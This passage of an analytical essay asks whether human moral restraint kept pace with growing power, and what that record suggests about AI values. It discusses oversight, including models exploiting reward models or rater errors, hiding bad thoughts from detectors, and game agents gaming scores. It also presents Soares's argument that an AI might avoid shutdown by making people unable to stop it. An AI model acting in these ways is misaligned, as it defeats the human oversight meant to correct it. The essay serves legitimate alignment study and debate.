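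Millidge takes part of his evidence from a common way of training AI. Developers build a reward model, which predicts what answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the main system. The reward model is often only a small addition to a large language model, yet it works well. Millidge also observes that checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one. Small children also know what they want long before they can get it for themselves.

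These examples are most convincing when the judge can see and understand the outcome. Millidge thinks few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, but in the 1940s many doctors believed that lobotomies helped their patients. A very capable AI may propose plans whose effects are harder to judge than a lobotomy's. Millidge suggests that an AI could treat any outcome it was unsure about as bad. This would prevent some disasters, but the AI would also reject some good ideas, and it would not help when the AI was confident and wrong.

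Millidge also admits that a system trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's mistakes, especially if the system is much more powerful, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in the parts of an AI that act without planning. Given these admissions, much of Yudkowsky's worry remains, because he accepts that AIs can understand human values but doubts that they will act on them.

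In his AXRP interview, Pope said that an AI does not need an exact copy of anyone's values as long as it wants to be good in the future. He argued that being good in a particular case can be complicated, but wanting to be good is simple, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. Similarly, always being honest is simpler than lying only when nobody will notice, which requires constantly guessing what people will notice.

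His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that doing whatever people will rate highly is also a simple rule, and that it differs from being good whenever the raters make a mistake. Pope agreed that training pushes a model toward highly rated behavior. But he expects the model to keep thinking in the ways that earned good ratings rather than start pursuing the ratings themselves.

In the interview, Pope described a finding that shows why this isn't guaranteed. Language models can have an accurate internal concept of whether one sentence implies another, but when researchers train them further on exactly that task, the models sometimes rely on how many words the sentences share. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" share all their words, but neither implies the other. A model that relies on shared words can get a perfect score in training and then fail on new examples. The training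 data determines whether the model uses the concept or the shortcut. Developers may therefore be able to teach a simple value quite easily, but only if their examples distinguish it from everything else that would earn the same score.

### Three correction loops

Natural selection, societies and AI developers all correct mistakes, with very different tools.

| | Selection on genes | Societies on their members | Developers on models |
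|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often dozens of generations | Days for gossip, years for laws, decades for many norms | Hours to months |
| Who corrects | Nobody | Relatives, neighbors, employers and courts | Developers, increasingly with help from AI |
| What they inspect | Nothing, but the number of surviving descendants decides the result | Behavior that others can see or prove | Outputs, written reasoning and some internal activity |
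| When it falls behind | Culture changes living conditions within a few generations | New powers spread before people agree on rules, or offenders become too strong to punish | Models change or act faster than people can check them, or learn to fool the checks |

Selection kept up reasonably well while culture changed slowly. Mowshowitz notes that earlier societies also had groups that were bad at reproducing, such as monastic orders, but these groups were self-limiting. An order whose members have no children needs recruits from families that do. Now whole countries have fertility below replacement, and customs change much faster than selection can respond.

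Societies correct their members much faster than natural selection does, but they can still take decades to deal with a new technology. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and no American state required adults to wear seat belts until 1984. Society could survive this delay because cars improved gradually and each crash killed only a few people.

AI is improving much faster than cars did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Its March 2025 study found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, on mostly software tasks, and had reached about an hour. At that rate, the length would grow about 11-fold in the two years that a legislature might take to pass a law, and about 35% during a three-month safety review.

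Developers can work at closer to this speed, since they can retrain a model within months and change its instructions within hours. Their methods also have to keep working as the models improve. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and he expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques, although some would need adjusting. He made an exception for tools that inspect a model's internals, because a new design may need new tools. He proposed testing his prediction by trying one item from each list together. He worried more about AIs that choose their own training data, since small changes in their values could build up over many rounds.

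Developers also have to understand what they are checking. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, and they sometimes needed AI help, but only because the records were so long. Volume alone can become a serious problem. If a reviewer needs one hour to check ten hours of skilled work, checking a thousand 20-hour tasks takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

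More reviewers, or AI reviewers, can handle the amount of output to check, but deception is a harder problem. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make predictable errors, which a model can learn to exploit. If developers train a model against a tool that detects bad thoughts, they teach it partly to have better thoughts and partly to have bad ones that the tool misses. Natural selection didn't have this problem because it depended on how many descendants people actually left, which they couldn't fake.

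Byrnes expects human supervision to work best while people still take part in nearly every step of discovery, because they can then say what they want each time a new option appears. They would lose that chance if AIs came up with ideas, tested them and built on them without human involvement. If an AI system made as many discoveries in a month as human researchers make in ten years, inspecting it monthly would leave as much room for surprises as checking on human civilization once a decade.

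## Whether restraint kept up with power, and by whose standard

According to the keeping-pace reading, people learned to restrain themselves as they grew more powerful. Two books make the best-known case that human conduct improved. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind, from murder to war, has declined over long stretches of history. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer described moral progress as widening moral concern, from family and tribe to nation, then all of humanity and eventually animals. Both claims could be true even if restraint grew more slowly than power.

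### Capacity and use

One way to make "kept pace" testable is to split harm into two parts:

harm done = capacity to harm × share of that capacity people use

Suppose a society's capacity to harm grows 100-fold while the share it uses falls to a tenth. Harm then rises 10-fold (100 × 1/10), and it would stay level only if the share also fell 100-fold. Someone who looked only at the share would see a great moral improvement, while someone who counted victims would see a disaster.

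This is true by definition, so it predicts nothing about history. Capacity is hard to measure, since nobody knows how many people the English of 1300 could have killed if they had tried. The two parts can also affect each other. Owning nuclear weapons may make a government more cautious, and a ban on handguns is an act of restraint that is counted as lower capacity.

A low share can also reflect safety instead of restraint. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern points out that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and asks whether Americans have become more humane or merely more secure. In 1780 Benedict Arnold tried to hand the British a fort that could have opened New York to invasion, and no traitor today could do anything comparable. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were involved in passing on nuclear secrets, were executed. Gwern suspects that the United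 States would execute traitors again if it were in real danger.

### Homicide, slavery and the vote

In 1278 a panel of royal judges in London reviewed the killings of the previous 25 years. They recorded 145, two of which began with a quarrel after a game of chess. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, turns such records into rates:

145 killings ÷ 25 years ÷ 40,000 inhabitants ≈ 15 per 100,000 people a year

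Eisner collected about 390 estimates of European homicide rates from before modern statistics, and found that homicide fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of its earlier level from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Rates rose again after about 1950, but by far less than they had fallen. His more recent estimates for the fourteenth century are 20 to 25 homicides per 100,000 people in London and about 100 in Oxford, where students were among the most frequent killers. London's rate in 2023 was about 1.2, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025).

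The early figures are rough. Estimates of London's fourteenth-century population run from 40,000 to 100,000, according to the University of Cambridge's *Murder map reveals medieval London’s meanest streets*, so the same number of killings can give rates that differ by a factor of 2.5. England also has almost no usable records between about 1350 and 1559. Better treatment of wounds also distorts the comparison, according to Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term*, which extends Eisner's series to 2023. More than 18% of the medieval London victims lived for at least a week after the attack, and modern doctors might have saved many of them. But even if doctors had saved three-quarters of all victims, a rate of 20 would have fallen only to 5, still about four times the present rate.

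People therefore seem to use much less of their capacity to kill one another than they once did, but it is less clear that they want to kill less. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical debate, reports the suggestion that early modern states simply got better at keeping the peace. Those states also acquired the means to kill on a much larger scale, and homicide rates leave out war and genocide.

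The law on slavery changed even more completely. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Mauritania was the last country to do so, in 1981. But the practice continues, and the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were in forced labor or forced marriage in 2021. That is four times as many people as slave traders shipped from Africa across the Atlantic over more than three centuries, though the modern definition is broader. It is about 1 in 160 people worldwide, whereas 1 in 8 people in the United States lived in slavery in 1860.

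Other legal rights have spread too. The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), notes that Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, and that almost every country now gives all adults at least a formal right to vote. He also cites the World Values Survey, begun in 1981, in which each generation has expressed more tolerant views than the one before and has kept them as it aged.

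### Nuclear weapons and war

Nuclear weapons brought the largest jump in the human capacity to harm. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with two bombs in August 1945. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and is now roughly 12,000. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these weapons have caused no harm in war since then, even when the stockpile was largest.

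But some of this may be luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would have been 0.99^81, or about 44%. At 2% a year it would have been about 19%, and at 5% less than 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it hardly distinguishes a risk of 1% from a much smaller one. Even a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century. The evidence is also biased, because an all-out war might have left few people to study the record.

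Researchers disagree about whether war in general has declined. Pinker emphasizes that the great powers have avoided fighting one another directly for decades and that fewer people die in war, relative to population, than in the first half of the twentieth century. But the sizes of wars appear to follow a power law, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so long quiet periods can occur by chance. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that the data show no decline. Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. But Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel found that wars since 1950 have been smaller relative to the world's population. The decline may well be real, but the peace has been too short to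 prove that people have become more restrained.

### Farmed animals

The treatment of animals is the clearest evidence against the view that human restraint kept pace with power. According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, most of them chickens. The human population grew about 2.6-fold over that time, so the number per person rose from fewer than three a year to about ten. Farmed fish, which these figures leave out, may add about 100 billion more.

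Cheap feed, antibiotics and faster-growing breeds let farmers raise far more animals in crowded sheds. Attitudes may have changed much less. *The moral circle is not a circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that factory farming probably did not shrink the moral circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. If so, harm grew because capacity grew and no restraint developed to offset it. Some restraint has followed, such as the European Union's 2012 ban on the barest cages for laying hens, but it is small compared with a tenfold rise.

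Sauer is optimistic about moral progress in general, but he calls the treatment of animals "tremendous moral regress" and accepts that it may cancel out all the gains in human life. Whether it does depends on how much animals count. If they don't matter at all, their treatment offsets none of the gains. If the suffering of one slaughtered animal matters a thousandth as much as a murder, the 80 billion animals slaughtered each year are as bad as 80 million murders, while fewer than half a million murders actually occur.

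### Judging the past by present standards

People usually judge whether restraint kept up with power by the standards of their own time, which can make any history look like progress. Suppose a society has yes-or-no views on 100 moral questions, and each century it changes its mind on ten of them, picked at random. On average, the society of five centuries ago would agree with today's answers on 66 questions, and the society of each later century would agree on 70, 76, 82 and then 90. People today would see steady progress toward the truth, even though the changes were random. People living five centuries ago, judging the same changes by their own standards, would see a steady decline.

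The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that attitudes to war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage have moved in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society, and that the best explanation is that people are slowly discovering moral truths. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson accepts the trend but thinks rising wealth explains it better. He adds that learning should not produce a predictable trend, because anyone who could foresee where their opinion would end up ought to adopt that opinion at once. A steady trend rules out pure chance, but it doesn't show that values have improved, because they could also get steadily worse.

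Many philosophers avoid the problem by starting from changes they assume almost everyone will accept as progress, such as abolition, and then trying to explain them. Sauer and colleagues report the objection that this approach takes the status quo and Eurocentric ideas for granted.

Still, judging by present standards does not always favor the present. People often condemn what their own society does, as Sauer condemns factory farming, whereas today's society gets a perfect score in the example with 100 questions. Sauer thinks moral standards tend to rise faster than behavior improves, which can make an improving society look worse to its members.

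### Beings that left the moral circle

Another problem with Singer's version of progress is that which beings people care about depends partly on which beings they believe exist. Gwern argues that modern people have dropped about as many beings from the moral circle as they have added, and don't notice because they no longer believe in or care about the ones they dropped. Gods are the largest group. The Greek historian Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and heard him complain that Athens was neglecting him. The Athenians took this seriously and made amends.

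The dead have also lost their influence. William of Wykeham, a rich bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. The college now has one chaplain and holds prayers for Wykeham twice a year.

Anyone who says that nobody lost anything when people abandoned the gods and the dead, because gods don't exist and prayers don't help the dead, must also discount some of the evidence for progress. Some apparent moral improvements may also reflect changes in factual beliefs. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have not become kinder, just as a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice. Some of the decline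 in racism may likewise have come from learning that old claims about racial differences were false.

Prisoners are a harder case for Singer, because everyone agrees that they exist and can suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people in detention were sexually abused in 2008, and doubts that modern prisons are much better than flogging, where spectators could at least count the lashes. The history of judicial torture also looks more like a cycle than a trend. In parts of northern Europe it was rare before Roman rule, common under it, rare afterwards, and common again when later states revived Roman law. Those states eventually gave it up.

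Gwern's examples show that the circle has changed shape, but not that it has shrunk as much as it has grown. Comparing Pan with the millions of people freed from slavery requires a prior view about who matters. Sauer accepts that the circle has contracted in places and thinks this was often an improvement. For example, courts no longer try pigs, and Germany abolished the legal privileges of its nobility in 1919. He concludes that the size of the circle is a poor measure of progress, because people need independent moral reasons to tell good expansions from bad ones. This is a sensible answer to Gwern, but it doesn't explain where those reasons come from.

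### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson judges a culture by whether it helps the people who share it to survive and multiply, a standard that does not depend on modern morality. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that recent changes in values are mostly drift, meaning change that nothing has tested for usefulness. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed the ones whose customs worked badly, and their neighbors replaced them. Today activists change norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival. Elites around the world share a single culture, and cultures hardly ever die out, so bad changes can pile up.

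In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson compares cultural drift to what happens in companies. Company cultures tend to get worse with time, even though managers have a great deal of money at stake and can fire almost anyone. Industries improve mainly because good companies replace bad ones. Nobody has as much power over a civilization as managers have over a company, and there are too few civilizations for replacement to work well.

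Low fertility is Hanson's main example of harmful drift, but he thinks the same process may have brought more democracy and leisure, and less war and religion. He can therefore accept most of the facts that Pinker takes as evidence of people becoming more peaceful, without calling them progress. Hanson sees them as signs that cultures no longer face the pressures that kept them fit.

He has a good case on fertility, because a culture whose members have too few children will shrink unless it attracts newcomers. His case is weaker for the rest of the list, because a lack of selection makes harmful changes more likely to last but doesn't show that any particular change is harmful. Fighting fewer wars probably helps a culture survive, especially when its enemies have nuclear weapons.

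Survival is also a strange measure of moral worth. Hanson warns people who don't care whether their behavior is adaptive that maladaptive lineages die out and can then achieve nothing. This gives people with long-term aims a reason to want their culture to last, but it doesn't show which aims are good. The old selection pressures worked partly through famine and massacre, and a culture could do well under them by enslaving its neighbors.

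### Sauer's defense of moral progress

One of Sauer's two replies to the charge of circularity is that people also judge old science and technology by present standards, because they have no others. This comparison helps him less than he suggests, since the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects cruel customs.

Sauer's second reply is better. If a society of chess players woke up as poker players, it would be arbitrary of them to call chess inferior. But suppose chess had suited some people and made many others miserable, and the unhappy players protested and won a few poker-like rules, then more. The new rules worked better for most people, neighboring societies copied them, and only a minority wanted to go back. Sauer thinks moral change has been like this, with later values growing out of earlier ones as people learned from experience.

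It is not enough for new values to grow out of earlier ones, because corruption can happen that way too. The companies in Hanson's comparison decay one small step at a time, and their employees may welcome each step. The useful part of Sauer's story is that people who suffered under the old rules objected at the time, and that people who had tried both sets of rules preferred the new ones. Historians can look for evidence of those objections and that preference.

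There is plenty of evidence that enslaved Americans themselves judged slavery to be bad for them. Tens of thousands risked their lives to escape to the northern states or Canada, and hardly anyone fled in the other direction to become a slave. Abolition also brought the United States closer to the principle its founders declared in 1776, that all men are created equal. About a fifth of the country's people were living in slavery at the time.

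### Measures that avoid the circle

Homicide is another good measure, because people in the past disapproved of it too. The London judges of 1278 treated unlawful killing as a serious crime, so the fall in the homicide rate is an improvement by their standards as well as modern ones. So is the fall in child deaths, since parents in every period have mourned their children. Sauer puts average life expectancy for most of history at about 30 to 35 years, largely because so many children died. He also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jeremy Evans to use a population's welfare as a stand-in for moral progress, since the two tend to rise together. However, welfare can improve without any change in morals, as when antibiotics save children's lives.

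The present also falls short by some past standards. Wykeham would probably admire Oxford's low homicide rate today but be appalled that only two prayers a year are said for him.

None of these measures settles much about animals. Past societies mostly allowed people to kill them for food, and animals can't protest or emigrate. In experiments, hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest, which shows that they want one, but not how much their wishes should count against a person's.

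Restraint therefore has a mixed record even when it isn't judged by modern values. It kept up with power in everyday violence between Europeans, and abolition ended a harm that its victims had always hated. Restraint has held so far with nuclear weapons, but that record is too short to show how safe people are. It fell far behind power in the treatment of animals, unless their suffering hardly matters.

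### When moral gains reduce fitness

Some changes that most people now regard as moral gains are losses by the standard of inclusive fitness. Hamilton's rule implies that making sacrifices to help distant strangers is one example. Such help can still increase the helper's fitness if it earns a good reputation or a favor in return, but an anonymous gift to another continent rarely does.

Sauer and colleagues describe a dispute about how far such care can go. Some writers think that competition between small groups left humans with minds built to cooperate with insiders and exclude outsiders, so a wide moral circle goes against human nature. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell reply that this view makes the abolition of slavery and the human rights movement very hard to explain. They think people can be generous to outsiders when conditions are safe enough. If they are right,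 concern for strangers is within human nature, but it can still leave those who act on it with fewer descendants.

The freedom to choose whether to have children is a clearer example. Legal contraception and laws against forced marriage let women decide how many children to have. Sauer counts greater autonomy as moral progress in its own right. Most women use that freedom to have fewer children than they could raise.

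| | Most people now approve | Most people now condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to increase a person's descendants | Saving one's children from disease | A ruler's harem of captive women |
| Tends to reduce a person's descendants | Choosing a small family, or giving up a great deal for strangers | Starting a nuclear war |

Fitness and modern norms agree about disease and nuclear war, so only cases like contraception and the harem can separate the two readings.

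In his account of drift, Hanson suspects that rich societies are returning to the ways of foragers, who had more leisure and less hierarchy than farmers. Farming cultures taught people to work hard, obey and raise large families, and he thinks wealth has removed the fear that made people follow those lessons. If he is right, a couple who choose free time over a fourth child are rejecting what their great-grandparents taught and leaving fewer descendants, but they may be following their innate drives more closely than their great-grandparents could.

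## Whether the moral record tells us anything about AI

Despite the mixed record of human restraint, optimists such as Scott Sumner expect the overall trend toward better conduct to continue in AI. Their argument needs four premises:

1. As people became richer and more knowledgeable, they treated others better.
2. Their growing knowledge, intelligence and wealth caused much of the improvement.
3. The same causes will improve the conduct of AIs that are smarter and richer than people.
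4. The AIs' good conduct will extend to humans.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41%. AIs might still treat humans well for some other reason, for example because their developers trained them successfully.

The word "smarter" is also misleading. As J. Storrs Hall noted, human genes have hardly changed, so people gained schooling, knowledge and wealth rather than raw ability. Humans' treatment of other animals is the closest thing we have to a record of how beings treat others much less intelligent than themselves.

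### Cooperation that may leave humans out

Peter McCluskey critiques Sumner's claim in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025). He is more than 90% sure that the entities who dominate the future will cooperate, partly because their ethical system will be at least as advanced as the human one. The trend toward cooperation goes back to the single cells that joined to form larger bodies. Economists can measure its benefits in income and life expectancy without relying on anyone's moral views.

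McCluskey is much less sure that the cooperation will include humans. The trillions of cells in a tiger cooperate, but the deer it hunts gain nothing from that. On this question, AIs take humanity's place, and humans take the place of animals or weaker peoples.

McCluskey recommends looking at how people treat cats and chickens. It seems to him that greater intelligence has not made this treatment more ethical, though greater wealth has helped a little. Most people know the objections to factory farming, but they respond more to the price of chicken. Cats do better because people enjoy their company, though owners still neuter them and often keep them indoors. He thinks parents now restrict children's freedom to wander in a similar way, like zookeepers who put safety ahead of happiness, and he can easily imagine AI treating humans like that.

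Luck also affects which animals people treat kindly. Dogs can show gratitude, and neighbors notice who is kind to a dog, so kindness to dogs helps a person's reputation more than kindness to octopuses does. McCluskey sees no obvious reason for a superintelligent AI to build its reputation by being kind to humans.

By McCluskey's account, Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral claims can be true only within a particular society and its history. Sumner does not rely on smarter minds discovering eternal moral laws. His example is an AI that Nazis built but failed to align. He thinks it would feel more sympathy for Jews than an AI that shared Nazi values. That may be right, but failing to absorb cruel values does not by itself give an AI kind ones. McCluskey thinks the example probably depends on contradictions within Nazi morality, which a wiser mind could resolve for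 the better.

### Why people changed, and whether AIs would

McCluskey suspects that the moral circle grew mostly because of practical tradeoffs, with only modest help from principled altruism. If so, the forecast for AI depends on whether the tradeoffs would be similar between AIs and humans.

Trade gives people a selfish reason to treat strangers well. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), cite research suggesting that long-distance trade is older than language. Groups too hostile to trade, intermarry or ally with their neighbors would have lost out.

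Economists add that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or fix 100 roofs in a day, while a person can write one report or fix ten roofs. If the person fixes ten roofs in exchange for five reports, the AI gives up five reports instead of the ten it could have written in the time it would take to fix the roofs itself, and the person gets five reports instead of one.

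But this argument assumes that the person keeps the land, food and energy that support them. If the AI could take these and use them to run a second copy of itself, it would gain another 100 roofs a day. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks did the same work for less than it cost to feed a horse.

The Aboriginal people of Tasmania fared worse. Several thousand lived on the island when British settlers arrived in 1803. The settlers wanted the hunting grounds for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so they had little to gain from the inhabitants' labor. Within about 30 years, violence, disease and forced exile had reduced the Aboriginal population to a few hundred at most. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies at the end of that period.

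Excluded people have also forced their way into the moral circle. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that many people adopted liberal values out of self-interest, and that norms that frustrate large numbers of people are unstable because they provoke resistance. In what is now Haiti, enslaved people rebelled in 1791, defeated a French army and founded an independent state in 1804. Farmed animals, which cannot organize, have gained very little. Humans could resist AIs for as long as the AIs needed them to supply electricity, build chips and make repairs. As AIs became more capable, humans would need this protection more, but it would become weaker.

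Powerful groups sometimes impose norms on everyone else. Cofnas builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of early human bands, in which a coalition of the majority used force to make would-be bullies respect the common good. A coalition of AIs might do the same to an AI that threatened the others, but its rules would protect humans only if the coalition needed humans or cared about them.

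Powerful groups occasionally protect outsiders even when doing so harms them. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, its navy freed about 150,000 Africans from slave ships, and more than 1,500 sailors died on these patrols, mostly of disease. But British abolitionists had first spent decades persuading Parliament to act. Humans could hope for similar help from powerful AIs only if some of those AIs already sided with them.

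Material security may be another cause of moral change. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect the chemical traces of predators while they are developing. The armor uses energy and slows them down. Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility to outsiders similarly develops where people see signs of attack, disease or competition from other groups, and eases where life is safe and cooperation is beneficial. They think this hostility varies by degree, and they call inclusive morality a luxury good because it spreads widely only under very favorable conditions.

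Buchanan and Powell argue that moral gains erode when harsh conditions return, or when enough people believe they have returned, and leaders sometimes benefit from spreading that belief. A review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews emphasizes that the theory predicts no uniform tendency toward inclusiveness.

A rich and secure AI would not need to defend itself, but it might still not care about anyone. On this theory, people become more generous in safe conditions because their ancestors benefited from cooperating with outsiders when it was safe. For an AI to become more generous in the same way, its training would have to produce a similar disposition. Fear might carry over more easily than generosity, since, as Soares argued, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. It could make itself safe by earning people's trust or by making sure they could no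 longer shut it down.

### Whether intelligence makes a mind good

If moral reasoning caused much of the moral change in human history, it is the cause most likely to carry over to AI. If Michael Huemer is right that people are gradually discovering moral truths, a better reasoner should discover more of them. Cofnas explains the spread of liberal values without such discoveries, pointing to self-interest and to richer societies' success in suppressing violence, which makes it easier for people to empathize. He doesn't regard empathy as a reliable guide to objective moral truth, and he concludes that growing agreement between societies is not, on its own, evidence for or against such truth.

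An AI that discovered moral truths might also ignore them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. His example is a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, that turns all available matter into paperclips.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for switching between two claims. The weaker claim is that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible. The stronger claim is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so alignment is extremely unlikely. Evidence that education tends to improve people would count against the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

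The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers evidence of this kind in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He doubts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that a paperclip maximizer could exist but thinks it would take some effort to keep so much intelligence from affecting its goals. In his view, education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He calls the Second World War an enormous test of the thesis, saying that most Nazi professors were second-rate and that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted smarter people.

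The war is poor evidence for this, partly because the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Germany also began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933 regardless of their goals, so many of those who later worked for the Allies never had the option of staying. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, enthusiastically supported Hitler. Eight of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates.

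Even a strong link between education and decency in humans might not hold for AI, which may lack the inborn sympathy that leads people to care when they learn how slaves live. Aaronson is more worried in his 2025 post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than in his earlier essay. He says he does not know whether goals and abilities are orthogonal in the sense that matters in practice, and he wants governments to be more cautious.

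In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by arguing, as Yudkowsky and Soares did about language models, that understanding an idea is not the same as caring about it. An AI might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would usually have no reason to change it, because doing so would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Dung's short summary of the paper compares the AI to a football player who wants his own team to win. The player has a reason not to switch loyalties, because he might then join the other side and make his old team more likely to lose.

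However, people do change their goals. Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never give up. Hunger strikers who starve to death for a political cause are hard to reconcile with this. Alternatively, he suggests that AI may be different because its training may fix its goals independently of its reasoning. If that is true, the history of human moral learning is a poor guide to AI.

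Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral and general learning depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, an AI with serious moral deficits might be worse at other things too. But a 2013 brain-imaging study of psychopathic offenders fits Dung's distinction better. When the men watched one person hurt another's hand, their brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked them to empathize, their responses were nearly normal, which suggests that they were able to empathize but not inclined to.

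A more abstract argument combines two views from moral philosophy. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41% toward internalism. If both views are true and a superintelligence could find out what is right, it seems the superintelligence would want to do what is right.

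Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not have protected anyone.

Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Developers can train a system to do well on almost any score, including meaningless ones. Some game-playing programs collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. This evidence is suggestive, but a system can earn a score without wanting it. Dung also leaves open whether developers could use just any score to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Ethics could play a role in such training, because nobody can write out a really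 complicated goal in advance. An AI would have to learn what the goal was, which involves some reasoning about which aims make sense.

Other critics of the thesis are no more comforting for humans. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality. It argues that AIs with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, would lose out to rivals because they would have to keep reinterpreting the goal as their understanding of the world changed. The winners would value intelligence itself. The essay uses human history as weak evidence, since drives that once led people into the next valley now lead them to map radiation from the early universe. A reader objected that ants are very successful without being clever, so competition might favor swarms of simple agents that copy themselves quickly. Neither AIs that value intelligence nor swarms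 of simple agents would have any particular reason to protect humans.

Better reasoning might even turn an AI against human values. Suppose someone learns that they believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because they took a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers think natural selection worked like the pill, giving people values that helped them reproduce whether or not the values were correct. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that such an argument, even an unsound one, could lead an AI to change its values and decide, for example, that humans have no special moral importance. Their lesson from the moral record is also the opposite of Sumner's. Given how people have behaved, they think an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause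 a catastrophe as prevent one.

An AI that wanted to do good would also need the right idea of what is good. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. They think the island is hard to find and that future people are unlikely to steer toward it.

Past moral agreement is a weak reason to expect agreement about what to pursue. Much of it concerns terrible things that people wanted to escape, such as slavery and the deaths of children, and people who agree on what to escape can still want different things afterward. But MacAskill and Moorhouse count a future as near-best only if it is at least 90% as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. AIs could fall far short of that standard and still treat humans decently.

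### How little kindness might be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hope that humans will one day share the universe with minds very unlike their own. They argue in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page in their book's online supplement, that most possible minds would not share this hope. The page uses a parable that Soares wrote in 2023 to illustrate how an AI's values could be very complex and still include no concern for anyone else. In the parable, engineers reassure one another that their AI's values will be complex. The AI then burns every human for fuel, along with young alien civilizations. It satisfies drives it picked up in training by filling galaxies with puppet shows in which no two puppets speak alike, though nobody is there to watch.

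Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who compared AI training to animal breeding, replied that humans do care a little about the weak beings they meet. People like having cows around, but they also care slightly about what the cows want. Christiano thinks humanity would willingly spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak beings want, and he asked why Soares was so confident that an AI would have a million times less kindness.

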